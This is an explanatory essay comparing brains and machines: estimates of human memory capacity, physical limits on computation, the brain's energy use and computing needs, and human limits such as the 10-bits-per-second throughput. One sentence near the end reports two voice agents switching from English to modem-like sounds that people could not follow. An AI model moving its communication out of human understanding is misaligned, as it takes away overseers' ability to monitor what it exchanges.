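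By 2023, Wang and colleagues had come to describe natural and artificial intelligence as "equivalent counterparts", both philosophically and mathematically. They wrote that machine intelligence "may surpass" natural intelligence in more respects through thinking, inference and creativity, and they no longer regarded generating intelligence as a privilege of humans.

The earlier theorem is consistent with both the 2011 comment that machines cannot exceed people and the later review that contradicts it, because two systems can share mechanisms while either is the more capable. A bicycle and a racing motorcycle, for example, both roll on wheels. Anyone who cites Wang for a proof that machines cannot exceed people is relying on the 2011 comment, which was not proved.

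### How much a brain can store

*Discovering the Capacity of Human Memory* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2003) estimates that human memory can hold on the order of 10⁸⁴³² bits and suggests that this figure would help to reveal the gap between natural and machine intelligence.

Commenters on Techdirt's *Brain Still Has A Bit More Memory Than Computers* (2003) questioned the researchers' estimate of the brain's capacity. One pointed out that the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and that physicists had put its total storage capacity at about 10¹²⁰ bits. A brain is part of the universe, so it can't hold more than that. Another commenter suspected that the researchers had counted something other than physical bits.

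The number almost certainly comes from counting possible connections. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with roughly 1,000 connections. The number of ways to choose 1,000 partners from 10¹¹ neurons is close to (10¹¹)¹⁰⁰⁰ divided by 1,000 factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The numerator is 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ and the denominator is about 10²⁵⁶⁷·⁶, so the result is about 10⁸⁴³²·⁴. This matches the number's exponent to four digits, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

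If that is the derivation, 10⁸⁴³² is a number of configurations, and the capacity in bits is its base-2 logarithm. Similarly, the AND gate's 10,000 inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, but each pattern is only 10,000 bits long. The base-2 logarithm of 10⁸⁴³²·⁴ is about 28,000, so specifying one neuron's partners takes about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. Specifying them for all 10¹¹ neurons takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits.

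Even this corrected figure is on the high side, because it is calculated as if any neuron could connect to any other and the brain could use every wiring diagram to store something different. Real neurons mostly connect to those within reach.

Other researchers have estimated the brain's memory capacity from the sizes of synapses, which change with experience. According to the Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*, researchers already knew that the largest synapses were 60 times the size of the smallest, and a team at the institute found size differences as small as 8%. The team calculated that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which gives about 4.7 bits each. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* puts the total number of synapses at some 100 trillion. At 4.7 bits per synapse, that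 makes 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes.

The press overstated this finding beyond what the arithmetic supports. Terrence Sejnowski, one of the researchers, spoke of raising conservative estimates tenfold to "at least a petabyte", according to the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought*. At 4.7 bits per synapse, storing a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would take 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses. That is above the usual range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ given in Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*

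The tenfold increase is doubtful too. Scientific American reports that scientists previously recognised three sizes of synapse. Going from three sizes to 26 is almost a ninefold increase, but it raises the information per synapse only from about 1.6 bits to 4.7, a factor of three. A later study supported the larger number of sizes, and Mensa's *The brain can store nearly 10 times more data than previously thought* repeats the near-tenfold claim. If that claim comes from the ratio of sizes, it is a mild version of the mistake in the 2003 paper. The 4.7 bits are also an upper limit, reached only if all 26 sizes are equally common, so each synapse carries less if most are small.

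Landauer (1986) took a different approach, using people's performance to estimate how much they actually remember, and arrived at around 10⁹ bits, or roughly 125 megabytes. The estimates therefore span a very wide range.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits |
|---|---|
| What adults remember, judged from performance (Landauer) | about 10⁹ |
| Synapse sizes, with 10¹⁴ synapses | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Choice of 1,000 partners for each neuron | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
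| Sejnowski's petabyte | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| All nerve impulses in a lifetime (John von Neumann) | 10²⁰ |
| Published figure from 2003 (Wang and colleagues) | 10⁸⁴³² |

Merkle considers von Neumann's figure almost certainly too high because it counts every signal the brain ever sends, including those that leave no trace. The gap between the first two rows is more interesting, since synapses seem to have room for several hundred thousand times more information than people retain. Landauer speculated that this surplus lets people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively. Scientific American quotes a memory researcher who doubts that storage capacity limits human memory.

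A high estimate of the brain's hardware capacity is weak evidence of how much a person can learn, and by sensible estimates, brains and machines do not differ greatly in storage. Fifty ordinary 20-terabyte disks hold a petabyte. Physics would allow a kilogram of matter to store vastly more than a brain or a current machine.

### Use outside the field

Cognitive informatics has the outward signs of an established discipline. Its annual IEEE conference has met in cities including London, Beijing and Hong Kong, and in Oxford in 2017. The 2023 review's co-authors include Tony Hoare, a pioneer of methods for proving programs correct, and Bernard Widrow, who co-invented an early learning rule for artificial neurons. Wang founded both the conference and the *International Journal of Cognitive Informatics and Natural Intelligence*, and was the journal's first editor-in-chief.

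Exaly's *yingxu wang publication by citations* (2024) lists 270 papers by Wang with 6,536 citations from 1,154 citing authors. The most cited paper, with 356 citations, appeared in the journal Wang founded. The next two, on the layered brain model and on an algebra for describing software, appeared in an IEEE journal and in *Annals of Software Engineering*. The record is respectable, but nearly six citations per citing author suggests a fairly small community that cites Wang repeatedly. Citation counts also don't show whether anyone has tested the models or built on them.

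Researchers outside the field have not accepted its boldest results. In 2022, Wang published proofs of two famous conjectures about prime numbers, Goldbach's and the twin-prime conjecture. The 2023 review describes these proofs as a pinnacle of Wang's mathematics, but number theorists continued to treat both conjectures as unproved.

Janusz Kacprzyk of the Polish Academy of Sciences, who contributed to both the 2018 and 2023 papers, suggested in the earlier one that the field might become a more powerful source of practical tools through an "outer" cognitive informatics, based on what people can observe and judge, because nobody sees what goes on inside the brain. In his example, regional planning, he combined official targets for seven quality-of-life indicators with residents' opinions of the results, and allowed for known biases in human judgement. He reports that planners in Asia and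 Europe have used the underlying model for years.

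## The argument that physics allows far more computation than a brain performs

Brains and computers both need energy and take up space, and physicists can calculate how much computation a given amount of energy and matter allows. Such calculations are a better guide to how capable a mind could become than Wang's units for knowledge and intelligence, which give no way to work this out. Kurzweil, Bostrom and others who expect superintelligence rely on calculations of this kind.

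Kurzweil (2005) estimates in *The Singularity Is Near* that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ calculations per second, and that a "cold" one-kilogram computer could perform 10⁴². He says this is 10¹⁶ times the power of all human brains together, which is correct for ten billion brains at his low estimate but a thousand times too high at his high one. He puts the limit for a universe saturated with intelligence at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second.

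Bostrom instead compares components, in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He writes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. If a signal has to cross a system and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be no bigger than about 0.11 cubic metres, but an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet.

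In *How smart could a superintelligence get*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use clock speeds to estimate how fast existing hardware could run human-style thought. They suppose that imitating one nerve impulse takes a thousand transistor switches in a row. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times, so on that assumption the hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The estimate leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Scientists don't agree on how much computation that takes, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed many more steps in a row.

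### Limits on energy, speed and storage

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM and not the Landauer who estimated how much people remember, worked out the least energy that erasing a bit can take:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Lloyd explains why erasing a bit releases heat in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The laws of mechanics never merge two different states into one, so the difference must survive in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

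At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). A resting body uses roughly 100 watts, so the brain runs on about 20 watts and can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Hard thinking barely changes this limit, since the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar (2025) reports that goal-directed thought uses only about 5% more energy than rest.

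Physics also limits how fast a system can compute. The biophysicist Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that a system of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For a 1.4 kg brain, that is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Lloyd reports that critics said the derivation misread the quantum uncertainty relation between energy and time.

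Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later established a similar limit more rigorously. They proved that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least h/4E to change into a state that can be reliably distinguished from the first. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a machine can do at most 4E/h elementary operations per second. Splitting the machine into more parts doesn't raise the total, because each part then has less energy and runs more slowly.

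The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived from the study of black holes, limits how much information a region of space can store. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A sphere with the volume of a human brain has a radius of about 7 centimetres.

| Limit | What it bounds | Formula | Value for a brain of 1.4 kg, 20 W and 310 K |
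|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Bits erased per second with power P | P / (kT ln 2) | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Bremermann | Bits processed per second | mc² / h | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Margolus–Levitin | Operations per second | 4mc² / h | 8 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Bekenstein | Bits stored | 2πRmc² / (ħc ln 2) | 2.5 × 10⁴² |

The Landauer figure is much smaller than the two below it because it depends on the power a brain uses, while the others depend on all the energy in the brain's mass. Atomic nuclei hold nearly all of that energy in a form that neither brains nor computers can use.

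### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied the last two limits to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer. At the Margolus–Levitin limit, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. For storage, Lloyd used a tighter method than Bekenstein's. He counted the states that a kilogram of energy could occupy in a litre, which gave the 10³¹ bits that Wiedermann cites.

To use all that memory, the machine would have to turn its matter into energy, so its inside would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to remove errors as heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach these limits, and suggests that the heat from errors is a reason to run well below them.

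Lloyd's estimate for matter in its ordinary state is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped 10¹⁵ times a second, together they would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure for a cold computer, and it is still an upper estimate, since no one knows how to control so many nuclei. Getting data in and out would also be slow. Reading just 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

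### How much the brain computes

Working out how far a brain falls short of 10⁴⁰ requires an estimate of how much it computes. The most thorough estimate is in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation.

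The main estimate starts from synapses. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each receives 0.1 to 1 nerve impulses a second. Imitating the effect of one impulse might take a single FLOP, or up to 100 if one allows for complications and learning. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOPs per second, and multiplying the high figures gives 10¹⁷. Computing when each neuron fires adds about as much again. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second is enough to match human performance, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

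Neuroscientists have no consensus on how much computation the brain performs. The estimate would rise to about 10²¹ operations per second if each neuron needed as much computation as an artificial network trained to imitate a detailed model of one neuron. But a more efficient method than the brain's might need fewer than 10¹³.

The ratio of a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second to its Landauer limit of 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, about one seven-millionth, doesn't measure how close the brain is to that limit, because a FLOP is not a bit erasure. A FLOP is an arithmetic operation that a chip carries out through many simple logical steps, and the number of bits those steps erase depends on the circuit. An AND gate loses information, since an output of 0 doesn't reveal which inputs produced it, but a circuit that kept every input could do the same arithmetic without erasing anything. A synapse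 might erase many bits to produce an effect that a computer can imitate with one FLOP.

If we assume the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to match it, its 20 watts of power limit the requirement to at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs per second. Carlsmith thinks a higher requirement is unlikely but doesn't consider the reasoning conclusive.

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a kilogram of Lloyd's ordinary matter, at 10⁴⁰, could do 10²⁵ times as much. Even if the brain reaches the cap of 7 × 10²¹, the matter could still do about 10¹⁸ times as much. Estimates for the brain are very uncertain, but the conclusion that general physical laws don't hold minds near the human level holds across this range.

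### Why brains can't simply grow

Even so, people may be close to the limits of brains built from neurons. Douglas Fox's *Scientific American* article *The Limits of Intelligence* explains why evolution can't easily make neurons smaller, faster or more numerous.

A neuron sends impulses along an axon, a thin fibre that branches out to other cells. The impulse depends on ion channels, proteins that open to let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. These channels are so small that heat alone can open them. The Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin compares a channel to a valve with a spring. A stiffer spring would prevent accidental openings, but opening the valve would take more energy. Neurons have channels with loose springs, but they have so many that one false opening rarely matters.

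A thin axon has room for only a few ion channels. Laughlin and colleagues calculated that in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres in diameter, one channel opening by accident can set off a false impulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false impulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Laughlin concludes that the neurons in the brain's grey matter are close to the physical limit.

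Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling the width doubles the energy use and raises the speed by only about 40%. Thick axons also push neurons further apart, so signals have further to travel. In bigger brains, wiring takes up a larger share of the volume, and neurons can't add enough connections to stay as well linked. Signals take over 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size*, a mathematical study of the cortex, suggests that large brains have to give up some computing power to save energy and space.

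Primates escaped part of this problem because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. A human brain holds 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kg, while a rodent would need a 45 kg brain to hold the same number, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a revised version of Fox's article. Food also limits how many neurons an animal can support. Other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and forage for up to eight hours a day. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking allowed human ancestors to support more neurons by getting more calories out of food.

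Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead. Either way, a computer has no ion channels, doesn't need to forage, and can be as large as its owner can afford. These results are good evidence that biological evolution won't make people much cleverer, but they provide almost no evidence about machines.

### Where the brain's energy goes

The brain uses much of its energy to move information around. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) divided the chemical energy that cortical neurons use between computation and communication, which includes nerve impulses and the other processes that pass signals on. They estimated that communication takes about 97% of the combined energy.

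The ratio of communication energy to computation energy is uncertain. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put it at just over 20. Fox's article gives communication 80% of the cortex's energy, a ratio of 4. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin predicted that in rodents nerve impulses take 47% of signalling energy and their effects on the receiving neurons take 34%. The ratio depends heavily on whether those effects count as communication or computation.

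Levy and Calvert also conclude that a neuron uses about 10⁸ times as much energy to compute as physics requires. Their 2020 figures allow a rough check. About 16 billion cortical neurons, each handling 7 bits a second, together use 0.2 watts, or nearly 2 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit. Landauer's minimum is several hundred million times lower.

Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reports a theoretical estimate that the brain uses only 1.26 times Landauer's minimum energy, along with a maximum of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second. This estimate differs from Levy and Calvert's by a factof nearly 10⁸, so the two must define a computation differently. Levy and Calvert count the information that a neuron extracts from its inputs, and an estimate can get close to Landauer's limit only by counting far more events than that. Levy and Calvert's way of counting seems more relevant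 to how much useful work a brain gets for its energy.

The dispute matters less than it may seem, because total computation depends on power as well as efficiency. Even if no machine could ever do more with a joule than the brain does, a one-gigawatt machine would still have the power supply of 50 million brains.

### What holds back present machines

Computers, too, spend most of their energy on communication. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives figures of about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. A kilowatt could power 5 × 10¹⁶ such additions a second but fewer than 10¹² such fetches. Chip designers therefore keep data close to the circuits that use it, and a machine's peak speed in FLOPs can be far higher than the speed it reaches on a real task.

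Adding two 32-bit numbers and discarding the originals erases about 32 bits. By Landauer's principle, this takes at least about 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature. Present circuits use about 200,000 times that much energy for the arithmetic alone. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) also finds that current processing speeds are far from the physical limits.

How current machines compare with brains depends on which of Carlsmith's figures is right. Nvidia's B200, a common processor in AI data centres in 2025, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision FLOPs per second at its peak and draws about a kilowatt. In 2026, AI companies were building data centres of a gigawatt or more. If cooling, memory and networking double the power needed for each chip, a one-gigawatt centre can run about 500,000 of them, with a combined peak of about 10²¹ FLOPs per second.

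| FLOPs per second needed to match one brain | Brains that a one-gigawatt centre could match | Power per brain matched |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 100 million | 10 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 million | 1 kilowatt |
| 10¹⁷ | 10,000 | 100 kilowatts |

By the lowest estimates of the brain's computation, chips are already more energy-efficient than brains, and by the highest they are thousands of times less efficient. The table counts only peak arithmetic. Carlsmith points out that a machine would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a whole brain, he didn't have the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

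The speed of light limits how large a fast machine can be. Light travels 15 centimetres in one tick of a 2-gigahertz processor, so a signal needs about 2,000 ticks to cross a hall 300 metres long. Anders Sandberg, who has studied the physics of very large minds, concludes that faster systems have to be smaller, and that beyond some point more computing power has to come from many elements working in parallel.

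A neuron that fires 200 times a second has a tick of 5 milliseconds. A machine running the same network 10,000 times faster would have a tick of 0.5 microseconds, during which light travels 150 metres. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, the machine would need 10¹⁹, or about 5,000 B200s and 10 megawatts, which would fit easily in a building 150 metres across. Using the whole ten-million-fold speed difference between neurons and processors would be much harder. Light would travel only 15 centimetres per tick, so at present efficiency the machine would have to give off about 10 gigawatts inside a space not much larger than a skull. A 10,000-fold speedup is therefore physically reasonable, at least if the software exists and moving data doesn't become the bottleneck, but the difference in clock speed alone is a poor guide to how fast a mind could think.

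Better efficiency would ease the heat problem, and Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits, so it does not set a minimum for all computation. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a machine can perform any computation without erasing bits. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to return its memory to the starting state. Engineers have built circuits on this principle, known as reversible computing, and Lloyd reports that they give off considerably less heat than conventional ones.

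Sandberg notes that a reversible computer still needs some energy, because correcting an error erases at least one bit. Taking in new observations also uses energy. Jake Cannell, whose essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that brains are efficient by engineering standards, adds that reversible machines have to be much larger or slower. Light could carry signals with little loss, but its wavelength is so long that optical parts are too bulky for the short connections inside a chip. In the discussion *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell also argues that even in a conventional machine, switching quickly and reliably takes several times Landauer's minimum energy. Cooling the computer doesn't reduce total energy use, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

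Cannell's points make it doubtful that engineers will get near Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ operations per second, and progress could also stall for ordinary reasons long before it reaches physical limits. In *How Long Before Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, to lose credibility well before chips reached any absolute limit. But a machine can do more computing than a brain while running far below 10⁴⁰ operations per second, and the data centres of 2026 already do so unless the brain's computing needs are far above Carlsmith's range.

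### Whether more computation means more intelligence

Kurzweil's comparison of a computer with all human brains assumes that intelligence grows with the number of calculations per second, but no law of physics connects the two. A cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but Fox writes that the cow isn't any smarter. Extra computing power also barely helps when the only method is to try every combination, as in the example of packing for a trip.

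Biology offers some support for a connection between computation and intelligence. In 2005, Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke reviewed the traits that predict intelligence across species and found a tight correlation only with the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed of their activity. People with more direct connections between brain areas also tend to have higher IQs. These correlations come from brains that share the same basic design, and they don't show what would happen at a million times the scale.

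Machine learning gives a better reason to expect a connection, because training turns computing power and data into programs that engineers wouldn't know how to write. According to Carlsmith, an image-recognition network called ResNet-152 takes about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. More computing power can therefore produce new abilities as well as speed up old ones, though how much it helps also depends on the data and the training method. Sandberg thinks that better algorithms may matter as much as faster hardware, and that improvements in algorithms are hard to predict or bound.

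Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose keeping AI safe by restricting it to roughly the computing power and memory of a person, but they warn that this wouldn't be enough, because a machine with human-level hardware could still think better than people do. If they are right, the number of operations per second neither guarantees intelligence above the human level nor rules it out. Running a mediocre chess player's mind a million times faster would produce a player who never ran short of time, but physics alone couldn't show how much better the moves would be.

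## Whether human capacity limits are general or particular to brains

Physics allows far more computation than a brain performs, but human capacities seem small even for the brain's resources. The brain has 86 billion neurons, yet a person can forget an eight-digit code while walking across a room. Machines need not share such limits if they come from the way neurons work or from our evolutionary history, but they will if the limits come from something any flexible mind has to do, though the machines' limits may be much higher.

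### Seven digits, four squares and ten lamps

In 1956 the American psychologist George Miller noticed that the number seven kept turning up in experiments. People can repeat back about seven random digits. When they have to say which of several reference tones matches one they hear, their answers convey about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling about six tones apart without mistakes. Estimating how many items are on a screen gives a similar figure. Frankland, Webb and colleagues explain in *No Coincidence, George* that Miller could not find a mechanism linking these results or convince himself that the match was more than a coincidence.

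One difficulty is that short-term memory seems to hold a fixed number of items, or "chunks", rather than a fixed number of bits. Seven random decimal digits carry about 23 bits (7 × log₂ 10), as much as 23 random binary digits. If memory held a fixed number of bits, anyone who could recall seven decimal digits could also recall 23 binary ones, but most people recall far fewer. Experience determines what counts as a chunk. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four chunks, or one chunk for someone who sees the year the Second World War ended.

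Experiments on vision give a smaller number. In a typical one, coloured squares appear at various positions on a screen and then vanish. After a delay, the participant says whether the square at one position has changed colour. Performance falls steeply once there are more than four or five squares. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan proposed that working memory, the store that keeps information ready for use, has a capacity of about four chunks when people can't rehearse or group the items.

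Webb, Frankland and colleagues note in *A tradeoff between generalization and perceptual capacity in recurrent neural networks* that people can identify roughly the same number of stimuli whatever range the stimuli cover. Poor senses therefore don't explain these limits. If people confused tones because their ears were too coarse, spreading the tones further apart would solve the problem.

Limits also show up in the time it takes to choose. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, with between two and ten lamps in play. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later with the choices measured in bits, and the points fell on a straight line. The result, known as Hick's law or the Hick–Hyman law, is

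T = a + b log₂ n

where n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time that doesn't depend on the choice, and b is the extra time per bit. People gain about 5 bits per second in such experiments, so b is about 0.2 seconds, and each doubling of the options adds about that much.

Any device that narrowed down n options by asking yes or no would need log₂ n questions, so it would also follow Hick's law. But a computer can use the lamp's number as a memory address and go straight to the right response, which takes the same time for ten lamps as for ten thousand. Hick's law therefore looks like a fact about how people choose, even though many other systems could show the same logarithmic pattern.

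### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected measurements like these from laboratory experiments, video games and memory contests. They conclude that human behaviour has a throughput of about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about 10⁹.

Their main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An expert types 120 words a minute, which at five characters per word is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average. Most readers who see "the next let" can guess the remaining letters. So the typist produces

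10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Meister put the same estimate another way to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, saying that the typist could produce roughly 1,000 (about 2¹⁰) different strings of letters in the next second. How hard the typist hits a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

The low rate at which people process information isn't mainly due to slow fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 11.8 bits per second before any solving began.

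| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
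| Recognising an object in half a second | 30–50 |

The figures differ by a factor of ten, partly because the methods differ. For instance, the speech figure still includes much of the redundancy that the typing figure leaves out. Zheng and Meister need only a rough number because the gap they want to explain is so large.

The figure for the senses comes from the cones, the eye's colour receptors. One cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion, over 100 million times the typist's output.

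This comparison overstates the gap. The typing figure excludes predictable information, but the figure for the eye adds up the capacity of every cone, even though neighbouring cones receive much the same light. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that the optic nerve carries at most about 10⁸ bits per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a lower estimate of 10⁷, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. *Vision* (2025) reports a separate 1950s estimate that people recognise about 40 bits of visual information per second out of roughly a megabyte that the retina sends, which is still a ratio of about 200,000 to 1.

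In 2025 the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply arguing that the brain as a whole works much faster than 10 bits per second. According to Xie and Alanwar, they accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but deny that it holds for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Someone who trips on a kerb adjusts many muscles within a fraction of a second, and counting keystrokes doesn't measure any of those adjustments. Sauerbrei had made a similar point to The New York Times (2024), though he found the case for conscious tasks convincing.

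The reply is right about the brain, but it doesn't explain why people have only one thought at a time. Neurons could support a faster rate, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. Zheng and Meister also doubt that conscious decisions need many neurons. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons, the equivalent of a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly finds food, courts and performs aerobatics with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 flies. Yet people follow only one conversation at a party, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that why people can't have many thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery".

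Evolution may explain why people think along one path at a time. Early nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from predators, and an animal can only be in one place and move in one direction. If human thought reuses the same machinery, it may have inherited this restriction. The brain's high energy use may also discourage parallel thinking. Neither explanation would apply to a machine. A faster connection to the brain would not help people much if the bottleneck is inside it. Zheng and Meister predict that someone with a high-bandwidth brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, and could use a telephone instead.

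The 10-bit figure measures how fast people choose one outcome out of many, not how well they think. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits in 180 seconds, or 0.03 bits per second. A beginner who moves after one second has a far higher rate but loses the game. A machine could therefore have a much higher throughput than a person without being more intelligent, or a lower throughput and still be far better at chess.

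### Limits that machines can escape

Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks human limits explain much of what is distinctive about human intelligence. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he argues that people have limited time to learn, limited computation, and limited means of communicating.

People get less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime, and sometimes have to learn from far less. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. People therefore need strong inductive biases that point towards the right conclusions. Machine designers can often collect more data instead. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

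People also can't add computing power to their own brains, so they break problems into parts. People who solve the Rubik's cube quickly learn a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves and aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. They need around 50 moves, while computers have found solutions of at most 20 moves for every starting position, but the computers' solutions have little structure that a person could learn. Griffiths similarly explains why moves by Go programs can look alien to experts. A program may choose a move because it slightly improves the chance of winning many moves later, without any nearer goal that a person could recognise.

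People rely on language, teaching, writing and institutions to share what they know because they can't copy it from one brain to another. Engineers can copy what one machine has learned directly into another, and many machines can gather experience in parallel.

Griffiths concludes that machines without these constraints may have a different kind of intelligence, and he doesn't treat human intelligence as a standard they must meet. Where the constraints apply to machines, he expects them to resemble humans more. In particle physics or cosmology, for example, there may be too little data for a machine to learn from volume alone. A program that has to adapt to a new user after a few interactions faces much the same problem as a person meeting a stranger.

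Griffiths's comparison of data depends on which data are counted. By age 20 a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar put at three to five orders of magnitude less than a large language model's training text. But they also cite a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. At Zheng and Meister's estimated rate of 10 bits per second, however, even someone who learned without sleeping for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. It isn't clear how much children learn from what they see without being able to report it, so the claim that people learn from very little data is better supported for language than for learning in general.

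The limit on communication is also partly general. Xie and Alanwar distinguish the need for a shared code from the speed of that code. Any two minds that share no memory, including machines, need common signals at any speed. The slow pace of speech, however, suits human listeners. In a demonstration from early 2025, two voice agents that had recognised each other as AI switched from English to rapid, modem-like sounds that people couldn't follow. Machines also can't always share what they have learned by copying, since one network's learning can't simply be loaded into another with a different design.

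### What human limits mean for designing AI

In *On Information Processing Limitations In Humans and Machines*, Dresp-Langley (2021) starts from the Hick–Hyman law and argues that people make up for their narrow conscious capacity with unconscious processes that run in parallel across the brain. In this account, experts facing great uncertainty can fall back on intuition, but current AI cannot combine conscious and unconscious processing. A system that leaves people in control of some steps can therefore draw on their expertise, while the reliability of a fully autonomous system depends entirely on its design. Dresp-Langley concludes that researchers should study human and machine limits separately for each field of use.

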